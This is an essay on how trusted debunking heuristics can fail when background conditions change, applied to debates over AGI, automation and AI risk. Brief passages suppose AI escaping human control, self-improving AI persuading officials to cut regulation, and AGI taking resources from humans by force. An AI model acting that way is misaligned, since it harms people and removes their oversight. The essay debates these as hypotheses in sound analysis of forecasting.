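# When Reliable Rebuttals Go Out of Date: Expert Debunking After Conditions Change, and the AI Risk Debate

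## What a stock rebuttal is and how it depends on conditions

A stock rebuttal, or debunking heuristic, is a counterargument that people apply to a whole class of claims because it has usually been right. When people fear that machines will put everyone out of work, economists answer that earlier machines did not. Technology critics have a stock rebuttal for press releases claiming that a new technology will change everything, and most people have one for predictions of the end of the world. These rebuttals save a lot of effort, but they depend on background conditions that people rarely state, and people can keep using them after those conditions have lapsed. Part of the debate over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether this has happened or is about to.

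Scott Alexander's essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates such a rebuttal with a security guard in a pillow shop. Whenever the guard hears a noise, he gets up to check whether it is robbers or the wind. It is always the wind, because nobody wants to rob a pillow shop, and after a while he stops getting up. Alexander puts the accuracy of the rule that it is always the wind at 99.9 per cent, but says the guard is no longer useful, because a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it would serve the shop equally well.

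Each noise can be treated as a claim that a robber has got in. The base rate is how often claims of a given kind have turned out true in the past, here about one noise in a thousand. The regime is the set of background conditions under which an observed pattern holds, such as cheap stock and better targets for thieves elsewhere. A regime change is a shift in those conditions that alters how often the pattern holds. The rebuttal can still be right most of the time after such a change. If robbers came to account for one noise in twenty, the guard could stay in his chair and still be right 95 per cent of the time, but he would miss fifty times as many robbers per noise as before.

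### The four parts of a rebuttal

We can divide a rebuttal into the class of claims it answers, the record behind it, the mechanism that explains the record, and the premise the mechanism needs. For the guard, the class is claims about noises in this shop at night, and the record is some years in which the noises turned out to be wind. The mechanism is that thieves go where the money is, and the premise is that the shop holds nothing worth stealing.

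A stock rebuttal's success rate depends on how broadly the class of claims is defined. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this point in *Rock is Strong*, a reply to Alexander. A rule that rejects every perpetual motion machine never fails, because physics forbids them, but a rule that rejects every ridiculous-sounding idea is much less reliable, because plenty of true ideas sound ridiculous. Mowshowitz very much doubted that a sceptic who applied the second rule to proposed Covid treatments would be right even 98 per cent of the time. Someone with a good reputation for judging claims about Bigfoot and telepathy can easily rely on it when judging drug trials, without noticing that the odds are different there.

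Track records also deserve some suspicion, since people often quote them without having counted. Mowshowitz calculated that a columnist with one known mistake would need about a thousand verdicts to claim 99.9 per cent accuracy, which would take ten years at two columns a week.

The philosopher of science John Norton argues that the mechanism and its premise provide all the justification for inferring new cases from past ones. In his account, summarised in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference: A Précis* (2025), true facts about the subject matter justify that step, and no general rule does. Marie Curie inferred from a single sample of radium chloride that every other sample would have the same crystal structure. One case was enough because nineteenth-century chemists had already learned how crystalline substances behave. The guard has thousands of cases but may never have asked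 why thieves stay away. By Norton's standard, his inference is sound for exactly as long as the shop has nothing worth taking, whether or not he has thought about it.

The perpetual motion rebuttal rests on the conservation of energy, which nobody expects to stop holding. The guard's rebuttal rests on a regime-dependent premise, meaning a condition, often unstated, that must hold for the rebuttal to work and that can stop holding. Most rebuttals about economies and societies rest on premises of this kind. Nancy Cartwright, another philosopher of science, argues in *Will This Policy Work for You?* (2012) that the causal rules used in social policy are local and fragile because they arise from particular arrangements of habits, preferences and technology. She writes that projecting a past pattern forward requires stable principles, and that "stable principles require stable substructures to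 support them."

Relying on a rule can itself make the rule's premise less likely to hold. Cartwright cites the Chicago School of economics, which argued that when governments act on a regularity in people's behaviour, people change their behaviour and the regularity disappears. Similarly, if word gets round that the guard never leaves his chair, the pillow shop becomes a better target.

### Three ways a trusted rebuttal can fail

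Suppose the guard ignores a noise and it was a robber after all. Three quite different things may have gone wrong.

The guard may have met a rare exception. Suppose a drunk burglar picks the pillow shop at random, and the next thousand noises are wind again. This is the kind of case Alexander describes. His essay also includes a volcano with a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year, whatever happened the year before, so the odds never change. David Hume made the point about weather in the eighteenth century, writing that a person who expects a better week in June than in December reasons justly, though experience is not an infallible guide. The guard's estimate of the odds was correct, but he may have misjudged how much harm a miss can do. A former lifeguard, commenting on Mowshowitz's essay, estimated that someone was drowning on roughly one in 100,000 of his glances at the pool. He noted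 that a lifeguard who was right only 99.999 per cent of the time would have been responsible for at least one child's death.

Or he may have applied the rule to claims it never fitted. For example, a guard might take a second job at a jeweller's that has weekly break-ins and ignore the noises there too. Cartwright describes a real case. A World Bank nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu fed children and taught pregnant women how to nourish them. Malnutrition fell significantly, and the bank's evaluators credited the project and others like it with half to three-quarters of the decline. The bank then funded a project in Bangladesh on the same model. After six years, Save the Children UK found malnutrition equally common in areas with and without the project, even though caregivers in the project areas had learned more about feeding children. The education needed supporting conditions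 to have any effect, and success in India was no evidence that Bangladesh had them.

The last possibility is that the odds have changed. For example, the owner of the pillow shop starts storing jewellery in the back room, and thieves find out. Only this case is regime change. The guard's record was real and he earned it in this building, but it is no longer a guide to how often he will be right.

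Economists who study forecasting also distinguish a rare exception from a change in the odds. In *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, David Hendry and Grayham Mizon separate "black swans", which are extreme draws from an unchanged distribution, from shifts in the distribution itself. If the distribution is unchanged, an outcome ten standard deviations from the average has a probability of at most 1 in 100, whatever the distribution's shape, so two in a row have a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. After the average shifts, outcomes gather around the new average, so those that seem exceptional by the old average come in clusters. Hendry and Mizon give the example of the average age at death, which has risen from around 40 to around 80 since 1400. Because the distribution has shifted, a death at 80 is now ordinary.

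The first surprise looks the same whether it is a rare exception or a sign that conditions have changed. One burglary could be the work of the drunk or of someone after the jewellery. The guard can wait for a second and a third, which is expensive, or he can look in the back room. Checking the premise directly is often quicker, but he has to know what the premise is.

The line between a stretched rule and a regime change is less clear, and depends on which cases the rule is taken to cover. Suppose the rule is "machines create new jobs", and somebody builds a machine that can do every job. If the rule covers all labour-saving machines, the odds for that class have changed, which is a regime change. If it only ever covered machines that do some jobs, applying it to the new machine stretches the rule. Either way, the past record gives no reliable odds for the new case. A regime change is probably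 easier to miss, because the new claim sounds just like the ones the rebuttal has correctly answered before.

### Why a long record is not enough

Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) gives the classic illustration. A man feeds a chicken every day of its life, then wrings its neck. Russell remarks that the chicken would have done better with "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature".

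Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that an unbroken run will continue as (n + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of successes so far. After 100 feedings, the chicken should be 101/102, or about 99 per cent, sure of breakfast. Its confidence rises with each feeding, so it is highest on the morning it dies. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula assumes that the chance of food, though unknown, is the same every morning, which rules out a change in conditions from the start.

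The chicken could consider two hypotheses. Either the man keeps chickens as pets and will always feed them, or he is raising them to eat and will feed them until they are fat enough. Both predict food every day until the slaughter. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first, and each feeding is equally probable under both. If the chicken starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, it should still think so after 100 feedings, or 1,000.

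The record has some value as evidence. If the man killed the chicken with a one-in-ten chance each morning, 100 safe mornings in a row would have a probability of about 1 in 38,000, so the chicken can reasonably reject that idea. More generally, a long quiet record is good evidence against frequent changes that are equally likely on any day, but poor evidence against a change whose trigger builds up over time. The chicken's weight is such a trigger, so each feeding both lengthens the record and brings the chicken's death closer.

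In the same chapter, Russell answered the retort that the future has always resembled the past so far: "We have experience of past futures, but not of future futures." He still thought nobody could do without projecting the past forward. In his swan example, someone who has seen a great many white swans may soundly infer that all swans are probably white, but he should be less sure if he also knows that colour varies a good deal within many species. Probability depends on the evidence a person has, and evidence from outside a run of similar cases can matter more than another hundred cases within it. For the chicken, such evidence would be what happened to last year's chickens.

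### AGI, partial automation and full automation

The AI debate is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do. There are many competing definitions. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and scores systems on ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth 10 per cent. Surveys of experts have used a more economic standard, under which unaided machines must accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

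Whether current systems count as AGI can depend on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that they are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the paper assessed this claim under the main families of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on psychological profiles or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and could not be settled under economic definitions without evidence of machines replacing labour.

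For most of the rebuttals, the economic side matters more than the test scores because it concerns what is left for people to do. Partial automation means that machines take over some tasks while people keep others. A forklift does the lifting in a warehouse, but somebody still drives it and counts the stock. Full automation means that machines can do every task. AGI would not bring that about on its own, since much work is physical and needs robots, and a machine that can do a job may still cost more than the person who does it now. Under partial automation, a worker displaced from 99 per cent of tasks can in principle move to the remaining 1 per cent, but full automation would leave no tasks to move to.

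In the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested that economists were sceptical about full automation partly because they had spent so long correcting exaggerated fears of partial automation that they had developed an "allergic reaction" to the idea of AI that could do every job.

People disagree about whether the old rebuttals still hold for AI. One view is that people should keep trusting rebuttals with a long record, even when they are applied to AI, unless someone produces strong and specific evidence that the conditions have changed. The other view is that advanced AI removes the conditions that made those rebuttals reliable, so their past success gives little reassurance about the future.

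## The case for trusting rebuttals with a long record

Nobody can examine every alarming forecast on its merits, and people who dismiss such forecasts unread have usually been right. There are serious arguments for trusting an old rebuttal even when the new claim is about AI, though critics attribute these dismissals to laziness.

### People who announce a new era are usually wrong

The biologist Paul Ehrlich spent half a century forecasting disaster from overpopulation. In *The Population Bomb* (1968) he wrote that "India couldn't possibly feed two hundred million more people by 1980." In a 1971 speech he said he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in the year 2000. India's food production soared during the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops that began in the 1960s, and the average Indian ate more even as the population doubled. The programmer Dan Luu, who retells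 this history in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), expected to find that Ehrlich had softened his views, but Ehrlich said in 2015 that his language "would be even more apocalyptic today".

A false alarm about changed conditions can do a lot of harm if people act on it. In 1967 Ehrlich called for an end to emergency food aid to India, and his book endorsed a plan that would have cut off Egypt as well. Both countries relied on that aid and would almost certainly have suffered famines without it.

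Ehrlich may have been unusually bad at forecasting, but Luu reviewed professional futurists' predictions in 2022 and found that every one of the futurists had been nearly completely wrong. Admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil cite his claimed accuracy of 86 per cent. Luu checked the same predictions and put the figure at 7 per cent. According to Luu, futurists usually defend themselves by saying that perhaps a quarter of what they predicted happened, though two to twenty times later than they expected.

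Bold forecasts help make people famous, so a review of famous futurists probably makes forecasting in general look worse than it is. Confident predictions that nothing will happen can fail just as badly. Luu also reviewed the predictions of Ed Zitron, a widely cited AI sceptic who called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue grew by 22 per cent the following year.

In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the essayist Freddie deBoer argues that people keep announcing new eras because they naturally take the time they live in to be the most important one, and because many are so unhappy with modern life that they long for something to sweep it away. He lists earlier believers in a great break in history. The Jacobins expected a republic of virtue. The Xhosa of southern Africa slaughtered their cattle because a teenage girl had promised that this would drive out the British, and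 a famine followed. More recently, very clever people expected the Human Genome Project to transform medicine, and the results were "notoriously underwhelming". AI enthusiasts reply that they have better reasons than earlier prophets did, but deBoer points out that the earlier prophets thought so too. He calls the prediction that tomorrow will be more or less like today "easily the best bet that any human being can ever make".

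Betting against a great break is a very good bet in the short term, but it gets worse over longer periods. If a break had a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year, the bet would have a 98 per cent chance of winning over one year but only about a 55 per cent chance over thirty.

DeBoer's psychological explanation would apply whether or not a great break was coming. It is a good reason to give little weight to how strongly AI enthusiasts feel, but it does not address their evidence. DeBoer did discuss some of that evidence, but this part of his essay has aged badly. He wrote that language models, the systems behind chatbots, cannot reason, and cited ChatGPT's loss at chess to a games console from 1978. In November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are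 Directionally Correct*, calls it perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

Economists also warn against announcing new eras. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff titled their history of eight centuries of financial crises *This Time Is Different* (2009), after what people tell each other before a crash. In boom after boom, investors and officials believed that they had learned from past mistakes and that the old rules of valuation no longer applied.

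The phrase is now a handy retort to anyone who says that AI breaks with the past. In the book, though, the people who used it were dismissing the danger of heavy borrowing, which over the long record tends to end in crisis. Reinhart and Rogoff's lesson is to trust a long record over a clever story about why it no longer applies, and in finance that meant being more alarmed. They also noted that a kind of crisis that looks rare in 25 years of data may look fairly common over centuries, so it matters how far back the record goes.

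### Simple rules can beat careful judgement when data are few

Another argument for stock rebuttals comes from statistics and would apply even if prophets had a better record. In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton explained why ignoring information can make predictions more accurate.

Suppose a forecaster estimates something from a sample of past cases, and imagine repeating the exercise with many different samples. Bias is the gap between the average of all these estimates and the truth. Variance measures how much the estimates scatter around their own average from one sample to the next. The forecaster's expected error, measured as a squared distance, is then

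expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise,

where noise is the unpredictable part that no method can remove. A flexible method can fit almost any pattern, so its bias is low. But when data are few it also fits the accidents of the particular sample, which makes its variance high. A rigid rule has more bias but hardly changes from sample to sample, so its total error can be lower.

Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrated this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing complexity to samples of 30 days. More complex curves matched the sampled days more closely, but a fairly simple curve (a polynomial of degree four) best predicted temperatures for the whole year.

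They report the same for a rule of thumb called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person using this rule looks first at the most reliable clue, such as whether one of them is the national capital. If that clue separates the cities, the person decides on it alone. If not, they move on to the next clue. They cite a comparison across 20 data sets between this rule and multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together. Regression was slightly more accurate on the cases used to fit it, at 77 per cent correct against 75. On new cases, take-the-best was more accurate, at 71 per cent against 68.

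A stock rebuttal is an extremely rigid rule. Suppose a sceptic always assumes that 2 per cent of alarms of a certain kind are true, when the real figure is 5 per cent. The sceptic is always wrong by 3 percentage points. A more open-minded rival who estimates the rate from 20 past alarms has no bias, but will typically be off by about 5 points through chance alone. The rival would need about 53 past alarms to do better than the sceptic. Nobody has that many comparable cases for threats to civilisation or for technologies as important as electricity.

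All this depends on the rule fitting its environment, which Gigerenzer and Brighton call ecological rationality. They argue that people should ask where each simple rule works, not that simple rules are good everywhere. If the real rate of true alarms rose to 20 per cent, the sceptic would be wrong by 18 points, and a rival with 20 recent cases by only about 9. But the rival would gain nothing from 20 cases that all came from before the change, and soon after it neither forecaster would have much new data. In the comparison across 20 data sets, the new cases came from the same data as the old ones, so it shows that simple rules work well with scarce data but doesn't test how well they work when conditions change.

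### Powerful technologies spread slowly

The most developed argument of this kind about AI rests on a mechanism as well as a record. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compares AI to electricity and the internet. The two computer scientists call AI "normal" but still expect it to transform the economy. They think this will take decades, because a new capability has to pass through several stages before it changes how people live. They distinguish invention (new methods), innovation (products that use them) and diffusion (the spread of a technology through firms and institutions). Narayanan's slides for a talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide diffusion in two and give a speed limit for each stage.

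| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Products must be reliable as well as capable |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn, and errors can be dangerous |
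| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

News about AI is mostly about invention. Lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions, as Narayanan remarks, so a model that passes the exam cannot necessarily replace them, though people conclude that it can. Adoption is also slower where mistakes can do serious harm. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in its own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. And many people can try a technology without using it much. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are old now, but *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (November 2026), by the technology scholar Lee Vinsel, still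 described the adoption of generative AI as thoroughly normal, even boring.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI soon takes over its own development, disagreed. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious users of AI, when the boldest ones determine how quickly it is adopted. Hospitals may take decades to trust a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, and most had not waited for their institutions.

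The group attaches even more importance to AI companies' use of their own models. A company can use a new model in its own research immediately, because it faces little regulation and its staff are already expert users. The slow stages in the table mostly apply to adoption outside the company. The group expects this internal use to lead within two to ten years to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. The resulting systems could help remove the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy.

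The reply also criticises the habit of trusting base rates. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. The "growthers" extrapolated the rising number of cases and expected a pandemic. The "base-raters" thought that most of the world does not change very quickly most of the time, so very bad outcomes were unlikely, even if they could not say exactly why. The growthers were right. One case cannot show how often growthers are right, and the AI Futures Project itself brings up the scare over Halley's Comet in 1910, which came to nothing. In 2020, though, people could check whether the virus was virulent, whether it had already escaped containment and whether travellers could carry it abroad, instead of choosing between two general attitudes.

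Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They expected the effects of AI to be gradual even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. They did not think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), because the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the AI system, where a better design cannot remove them. Benchmark scores therefore cannot settle the dispute. Evidence that organisations were reorganising around AI in two or three years, rather than the decades they took with electricity, would count heavily against the thesis.

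By 2026 they were paying more attention to self-improvement. In a conference address that July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one that recursive self-improvement might bring. This is unusually candid for a stock rebuttal, since it names a condition under which the argument would fail. He still held that nothing a company achieved in the laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

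In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced STABL, a research organisation that will study how close AI is to improving itself. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities will. AI has improved rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to check, but they see a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers AI agents had produced.

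As Narayanan and Kapoor make clear in their newsletter, the slow-diffusion argument is about the economy and does not by itself show that AI is safe. On safety, they argue that people can keep AI under control without first aligning it, that is, without making sure that its goals match what people want. They note that a reader could consistently accept their economic argument and reject their safety argument. Someone who fears that a company could lose control of a powerful system in its own data centre has no reason to be reassured that law firms are slow to adopt new software.

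### The same arguments applied to AI risk

The AI safety researcher David Krueger collected eight stock rebuttals to AI risk in *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, here the danger that AI escapes human control and wipes out humanity. Two of the rebuttals restate the record of failed prophecy, in which people who raise the alarm about new technology have usually been wrong and extreme predictions rarely come true. The other six are complaints about the case for AI risk in particular: its supporters are outsiders, the idea comes from science fiction, nobody has explained concretely how the disaster would happen, no test could refute the idea, the disaster is too far off to plan for, and the systems AI researchers train are "dumb as doorknobs".

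Krueger takes the risk seriously himself, but thinks machine learning researchers may be right not to spend time on the case for it if all they have seen is a few headlines. Considering an argument takes effort, and people need some way to choose which ones to consider. He thinks they should not refuse to listen when somebody they respect presents the case well. This is a good defence of using heuristics to decide what to read, but a weaker one of using them to decide what is true, since a person who has studied an argument in detail has better evidence about it than how it sounds.

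Failing eight tests also sounds worse than it is, because the tests overlap. Almost any extreme prediction about technology resembles science fiction and lies outside everyone's personal experience, so a claim that fails one test tends to fail the others.

Krueger wrote the entries from the point of view of someone who had barely encountered the arguments, and a senior safety researcher complained in the comments that some were deliberate straw men. The entry about outsiders was never accurate, because experts had already voiced concern when he wrote it. The one about doorknobs described the systems of its day and no longer holds. Other entries are stronger. One comment divides the complaint about testing into two parts. Good research on a disaster that can happen only once is hard because researchers get no feedback, which had kept the commenter out of the field for years. But trusting only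 what experiments have confirmed would exclude most claims about the future, including many that people have to act on before they can check them.

AI progress since then has not improved the record of past alarmists. A post titled *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* uses that record to argue explicitly against the risk. It argues that human progress has survived a great variety of disasters, so a model in which progress simply continues, with no extinction, fits history very well. There may be good technical theories of why AI is dangerous, it adds, but even very good theories are often wrong. The point about theories is fair, and is a reason not to be fully confident in any detailed story of an AI catastrophe. The point about survival is weaker, because nobody could look back on a history that included human extinction, so the record would look unbroken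 whatever the odds had been.

### What a sceptic can still claim

Williams is broadly sympathetic to what he calls responsible AI scepticism. Responsible sceptics doubt what he calls the superintelligence perspective, which holds that AI will probably automate most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far better than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. But they accept how fast AI is improving. They don't call current systems fancy auto-complete, confidently predict that progress is about to stop, or assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could have.

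This leaves the sceptic with a presumption against dramatic change. Williams endorses the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and the superintelligence perspective predicts the largest and fastest transformation in human history. But he knows of no conclusive argument for scepticism. Sceptics must therefore accept that the people they think are crazy might be right, and Williams argues that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

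He also thinks the arguments show less than many sceptics suppose. At most, they show that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the effects on society more gradual than enthusiasts expect. The strongest of them are not arguments against the direction AI is heading in. This is a much smaller claim than deBoer's bet that tomorrow will be like today. Someone who accepts it can expect more time to adapt, but has no grounds to plan for a future much like the present.

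## The case that advanced AI removes the conditions

People who argue that advanced AI removes the conditions behind the old rebuttals mostly accept that those rebuttals were right about looms, tractors and spreadsheets. But they say the rebuttals depend on machines leaving something for people to do, as every earlier machine did, and that this premise would fail if AI could do everything a person can do. They add that experts, especially economists, have been right for so long that they mistake this new claim for the old error.

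### Why economists resist the idea of full automation

Carl Shulman made this diagnosis in the 80,000 Hours interview. The public tends to see economic questions in terms of protecting jobs and has repeatedly expected machines to cause mass unemployment. Even John Maynard Keynes expected working hours to fall much further than they have. Economists correctly answered that displaced workers move to other jobs and total output rises, and they had to teach this to new undergraduates every year. Shulman thinks this is how they acquired their "allergic reaction". They were right partly because machines could not do cognitive work, so people who no longer had to crank wheels or lift loads had other work to do.

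Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, who trained as an economist, had often encountered this reflex. He said economists had spent 250 years hammering the point into the public, so they feel an enormous intuitive scepticism when somebody says that this time machines really could do every job.

Shulman also found that many objections replace the hypothetical AGI with something close to today's systems. A typical one is that however good AI becomes at research, firms will still need marketing, management and entrepreneurs. But an AI that can do whatever people can do would do those jobs too. Several capable economists who told Shulman that explosive growth was impossible were assuming that the AI would fail at many jobs. Some of them changed their views considerably once they considered the actual hypothetical. Economists who decline to consider it often say that such a technology is too different from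 today's to be interesting. Shulman replies that large economic effects are no reason for economists to rule out a technology.

Shulman and Wiblin also criticise the evidence economists use. They say many economists learn about growth only from the last few decades, although the record over hundreds or thousands of years supports almost the opposite lesson. These economists also judge AI by what computers have done for the economy so far, which is less than one might expect. Shulman attributes this to computers having done only a small share of the economy's tasks. Doubling a country's computers therefore raises output much less than doubling its population, which roughly doubles output once investment has caught up, because the new people can do every kind of work. The world now does billions of times as much arithmetic as it did when clerks worked by hand, but extra arithmetic is worth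 little unless other work increases too. Shulman estimates that each doubling of computing power has brought roughly a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue. He would expect that fraction to rise to one or more if computers replaced people in all kinds of work.

If this is right, the record of computers is no more informative than the chicken's feedings, because machines that do a few tasks should have modest effects whether or not machines that do every task would have huge ones. The fraction of tasks that machines can do is a better guide, since a steady rise would support Shulman's view and no change would count against it.

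Wiblin applied similar reasoning to slow adoption. In 2024 he thought managers were a big bottleneck because they had to work out how to fit AI into their organisations. But if an AI could run a company better than any person, the owners could leave that problem to the AI, and adoption could speed up suddenly. The slow-diffusion argument therefore also has a regime-dependent premise, that people do the adapting. Shulman expects strong pressure to hand that work to AI because management is so valuable. Where the law required a human decision, he thinks people would rubber-stamp whatever their AI advisers gave them. This argument is more convincing for companies with competitors than for hospitals or courts, which can stay slow for a long time without going bankrupt.

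Shulman's account of the economists' allergy rests largely on his own conversations. It also has the same weakness as deBoer's account of AI enthusiasts, since people can hold a true belief for emotional reasons. But the point about the missing premise does not depend on whether economists have this allergy.

### Four complaints about economics training

In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that economics textbooks teach concepts that work well for most subjects but badly for AGI. He uses "AGI" to mean a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remotely operated robots that can do by itself what ambitious adults do, such as founding a company or learning a new skill. He stressed that no such system existed yet.

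He starts with the words "labour" and "capital". The visible difference between them is that labour is flesh and blood, but economists also attach unspoken assumptions to each word, such as picturing capital as equipment that makes workers more productive. AGI is not flesh and blood, so it is classed as capital, even though it would resemble labour in many other respects. Unlike a lathe, for example, it could decide to start a rival company.

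Byrnes then disputes the assumption that markets settle at an equilibrium price, using two familiar principles. The first is that population growth does not lower the value of labour in the long run, because people find new things to do. The second is that factories learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. AGI would be both a worker and a product, so making more of it would lower its cost without lowering the value of its work, and producers would always gain by making more. Byrnes compares this with humanity's growth from a few thousand people to 8 billion, and with the cyanobacterium, a microbe that is in effect a factory for copies of itself and can double in a day.

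One commenter objected that a market can clear at any moment while supply and demand keep growing, and that economists are very familiar with growth. Shortages of chips or electricity could also raise costs. Byrnes replied that engineers would design around scarce parts, and that brains show human-level computing needs little more than sugar, water and oxygen. He conceded that the expansion would not be infinite or instant. His claim that equilibrium is impossible therefore goes too far, but the objection is about how quickly AGI could multiply, and an economist could accept it without going back to thinking of AGI as a tool.

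He objects that economists treat growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces, as a measure of how much the world is changing. A new technology could upend daily life and barely affect GDP if it is very cheap and regulation keeps other industries expensive. The warning is fair, but it makes his own view harder to test. Anyone who won't accept slow growth as evidence against a transformation should name another measurement they would accept. The same commenter also replied, reasonably, that if AI transformed many industries, real GDP would capture it.

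Byrnes considers his last complaint the most important. Introductory economics proves that self-interested people do better by trading than by keeping to themselves, but it gives less attention to "killing people and taking their stuff", which is sometimes the most profitable option. He describes AGI as a new intelligent species that would eventually be smarter and more numerous than humans. People who have seen films about robots, or who know the history of colonialism, immediately ask what it would want and who would have the power. In his caricature, economics students stop asking because they have learned that AGI is capital, like an injection-moulding machine, which does not wipe anybody out.

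The case for trade assumes that neither side can easily rob the other, which is true only under some conditions. Courts and police usually ensure this, so textbooks can leave the assumption out. Whether AGI would want to rob anyone is a separate question, and Byrnes is very pessimistic about it, but his essay does not argue the point.

### How well the complaints stand up

Another commenter thought the real disagreement was about whether superintelligence was plausible in the next decade or so. Most academics in every field doubt that it is, the commenter argued, so economics training may not be the reason economists do. Byrnes replied that timing could not be the main issue, because people plan for the climate of 2050 and 2100, and anyone who expected superintelligence within 50 years would make it central to their view of the world. He was complaining about economists who had never considered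 AGI, and who took "that doesn't happen in real economies" as proof that it could not exist. He did not object to those who said that AGI would have drastic effects but was a long way off.

Some research supports the commenter. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, compared published forecasts and concluded that the disagreement was "about the AI, not about the economics". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise attributes the disagreement largely to AI researchers expecting AGI while economists typically do not.

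Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked four groups to forecast the American economy, both on their own expectations and assuming rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and works as cheaply and reliably as they do. One group was made up of superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth for 2045 to 2049.

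| Group | Own expectations | Assuming rapid AI progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even when economists assumed very powerful AI would arrive, they expected slower growth than America had in the post-war boom. Karger and colleagues also broke down the variance in the economists' forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16 per cent, and disagreement about how likely the scenarios were accounted for only 0.3 per cent. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. The dispute is therefore partly about how such AI would affect growth, not just whether it is coming.

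The 0.3 per cent is less striking than it looks, though. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of about 7 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. They typically expected that scenario to add only about one percentage point to growth, so going from 7 to 20 per cent would change a forecast by little more than a tenth of a point. Disagreement about the technology would matter far more among people who expected it to have large effects.

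The survey cannot show whether the economists had good reasons for their forecasts or failed to take in the hypothetical. When respondents departed from the scenario, they usually assumed slower progress in robotics, which is the kind of substitution Shulman complained about. But the scenario covered most tasks, not all, so an economist could sensibly expect the remaining ones to hold growth back. The results also count against Byrnes's emphasis on economics training. Members of the public, most of whom have presumably studied little economics, forecast growth only one percentage point higher than the economists did, and the typical AI expert's forecast was far below the 30 per cent a year that researchers call explosive. Byrnes told his critics that economists were no more to blame than computer scientists or neuroscientists, and that economics training was a contributing factor for some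 economists.

He also faced the complaint that he had ignored a growing group of economists who study transformative AI (AI that would reshape the whole economy). He acknowledged exceptions, and there are many more now. In July 2026, 16 Nobel laureates signed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. In September the National Bureau of Economic Research published a volume on the subject, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026).

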